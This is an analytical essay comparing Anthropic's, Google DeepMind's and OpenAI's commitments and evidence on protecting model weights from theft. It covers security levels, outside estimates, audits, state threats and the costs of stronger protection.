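The numbers also suggest that ASL-3 is stronger than Google's SL2+. On paper, ASL-3 probably is stronger against criminals, because Anthropic says it should be "highly protected" against them, while Google says only that it designed the extra measures in SL2+ to address them. SL2+ may be stronger against insiders, because Google's examples for it include a team dedicated to insider risk, and Google does not exempt employees with access.

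In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that no team, even one backed by a "top-tier" state, should be able to do catastrophic harm by stealing the weights of models that automate AI research. It says this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But RAND expects SL4 to stop most *ordinary* operations by leading states, and such a state would make stealing a model that could automate AI research a top priority. Anthropic qualifies its recommendation by saying the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. If those include a leading state, the level that fits Anthropic's description is SL5.

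At the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends less to the industry than it plans to do itself. It recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside applications and software updates, whereas ASL-3 is also meant to stop organised crime. Anthropic promises to keep its own measures at least as robust as they are now, so the gap does no harm today. But a competitor could follow the recommendation and end up with protections closer to ASL-2.

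#### A threshold that moved

Anthropic also recommends SL4 for models that help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, but it changed the threshold for this during 2026. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people making such weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have been a strong reason to say that the SL4 recommendation applied.

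The new wording is defensible because it describes a fairly specific case, while "significantly help" could mean almost anything. In version 3.4, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes uses the model to design and deploy a weapon, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Testers can at least argue about whether a model makes that possible. But a model could fall well short of replacing such a specialist and still be worth stealing, and Anthropic plans only ASL-3 protections for models both above and below the threshold.

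### What level do outsiders think the companies have reached?

The outside estimates are either informed guesses about security or careful grades of something else.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, has given the most direct estimate. In 2025, the task force aimed to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years. In *Security*, a talk published eight days after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few very advanced companies might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some others were much further behind.

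She presented this as her own estimate and said that none of it was public. She did not name the companies or describe a method. She works in contact with these companies, so her guess is informed, but it is about 18 months old, and they have tightened their security since.

Thiergart's talk suggests that some companies had not reached even SL2. She said that companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. RAND's benchmark for SL2 requires companies to keep weights off employees' machines. A company with a copy on a laptop could meet most of the SL3 list and still lose its model if someone stole the laptop.

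Oliver Habryka's November 2025 claim that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy is also an informed guess. He based it on the policy's wording, the general difficulty of protecting hardware from its owner, and conversations with between five and 15 people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights at about 50 per cent. An Anthropic employee guessed that people who can log in to the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to copy them. Neither had test results to support their estimate. Habryka was partly criticising Anthropic for promising too much, as he had long considered its security commitments unrealistically aggressive.

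The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a much clearer method. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute had collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. But none of the 37 indicators is specifically about weight security. The panellists also chose their own weightings, and the institute published only the average grades, so readers can't work out how much security counted. Anthropic's higher grade is therefore not evidence that its weights are harder to steal than Google's.

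SaferAI, a French non-profit, also rates companies' risk management largely from what they publish. Its ratings can assess what a company promises but can't show how strong its protections are, because that requires testing them with attacks.

### How good is the companies' own evidence?

A company can support a security claim by publishing the standard, saying that it complies, letting outsiders check, and publishing their findings. The table grades each company on these four kinds of evidence.

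| Evidence | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Yes | Partly: recommended levels, with examples of measures | Partly: a list of practices for High, nothing for Critical |
| Company says it complies | Yes | Partly: calls its security state of the art but names no level | Partly: called Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| Outside audit | Partly: auditors reviewed the initial design of the controls | Unclear: reports penetration tests but not who runs them | Unclear: its framework requires regular audits |
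| Published audit results | No | No | None known that cover theft of weights |

Anthropic has the best evidence of its security, but Google's weights could well be the safest of the three companies'. Google has run one of the world's largest computing networks for decades, and Thiergart said most people regard it as one of the leaders in security. However, its framework gives outsiders little evidence for judging how well its weights are protected.

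Anthropic could improve its evidence with little effort. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, but did not for the August 2026 report. Zvi urged the Trust to ask for one next time in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Version 3.4 requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has also redacted so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions.

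The caveats about security controls that Anthropic redacted in August might count towards the second condition, but the rule does not apply because Anthropic has not concluded that any model crosses the research threshold. If the rule applied, reviewers would receive the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. They would review the report without testing the defences themselves.

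METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another part of the February Risk Report, gives some idea of what such scrutiny can add. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. No comparable review of the report's appendix on weight security is known.

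### Are these models already targets for states?

Critics of the current standards argue that models that can find software flaws or speed up AI research are already worth a government's effort to steal, so protecting them only against criminals is not enough.

The argument is strongest for software flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. A foreign intelligence agency would presumably value such a model too.

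Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, as ai.rud.is points out, so a model's hacking skill cannot trigger a higher security standard under the policy. But the same blogger thought cyber capabilities had driven more of the changes in the August Risk Report than anything else. Google has a threshold for cyberattacks but recommends only SL2+ for it.

Both companies argue that those who could steal a dangerous model would gain little from it. This is fairly convincing for models that help beginners build a weapon, but much less so for models that help with hacking. Some foreign intelligence agencies could probably get past ASL-3 or SL2+ but do not have hundreds of experts in finding new security flaws, so they could steal the model and gain a great deal from it.

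The argument about AI research is weaker for now. Anthropic says Claude has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. To benefit from a stolen model, a government would need large numbers of chips and skilled researchers, and would have to rebuild many of the tools that Anthropic's staff use with it. But METR's point about acceleration applies here too. Version 3.4 sets the threshold at models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that help to double the rate of AI progress. A model that increased the rate by half would fall below the threshold but could still be very valuable to a country trying to catch up.

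A standard designed to stop criminals is therefore inadequate for the models that are best at hacking, unless the companies' actual defences are considerably better than the ones they promise. None of this proves that a state has stolen or will steal a model.

### Is stronger protection worth the cost?

The main arguments against stronger protections are that researchers would lose time, that rivals' security is weak, and that a stolen model is useful only for a short time.

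#### Slower research

Thiergart supports SL5 but describes serious obstacles to it. Government security clearances take too long for the AI industry. Dividing staff into small groups that cannot share information, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and many technical staff are not American citizens. Researchers do not yet know whether a company could serve customers at all under SL5.

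These are good reasons to doubt that a company could reach SL5 soon, but most of them have little bearing on SL4. Thiergart herself says that SL5 needs industry and government to work together, "unlike security level four and below". RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity noticeably more than SL3 does, but nobody has published a measurement.

Suppose SL4 slowed a company's research by 10 per cent, losing it 1.2 months of progress a year. A four-month lead over a rival working at full speed would then last 40 months. A thief who copied the weights could give the rival an equal model within weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for security, because the leading companies may be only weeks apart and a stolen model doesn't teach the thief how to build the next one. It still suggests that a company worried about its lead should count theft as a threat to it.

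#### Rivals with weaker security

Anthropic now shares Google's view that one company's precautions achieve little if other companies don't take them too. It adds that if careful developers paused development to build protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic accepts that this reasoning fails when it is ahead. Version 3.4 covers the case where Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic commits in that case to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed. This is the firmest promise in the current policy about its most advanced models, but it would rarely apply. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic would struggle to get clear evidence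 about them. The commitment also depends on a model's ability to do research, so a lead in hacking alone would not trigger it.

Williams and Freund describe another objection to strict requirements. If crossing a threshold forces a company to adopt very expensive protections or pause, the company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed it, and the public is misled about the risk. This is a weakness of policies like Anthropic's version 2.2, but it could also be a reason to build the protections before any threshold requires them. A company that had already paid for SL4 would lose much less by admitting that a model needed it.

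#### How long does a stolen model stay valuable?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind closed ones. If anyone can download an equivalent of a closed model a few months after its release, a thief who steals the closed model gains only those months. A thief who started copying the model on the day of its release and took 23 days would have a little over three months left before an open equivalent appeared.

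The estimate probably understates how much a thief could gain. Models exist for some time before their release, and a thief who took one two months early would have a six-month lead. The lag in the most dangerous skills may also be longer than the average across many tests. The lag also depends partly on security. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, as the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded, then blocking distillation would lengthen the lag and make the weights more valuable.

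Four months could also be enough for an intelligence agency to read the messages it wanted before defenders had equally good tools. Astra needed 29 hours to produce an attack on a browser in OpenAI's tests. If every target took that long, one copy running continuously could produce about 100 attacks in four months, and a government could run many copies at once.

Thiergart gives a reason to protect weights even from a country that has caught up. Near the point where AI systems do most AI research, rivals would have a growing incentive to sabotage each other's models, and even a short setback could have permanent effects. The four-month estimate also covers only how quickly one stolen model becomes outdated, but an intruder who stays hidden in a company's systems could take each new model as soon as the company finished training it.
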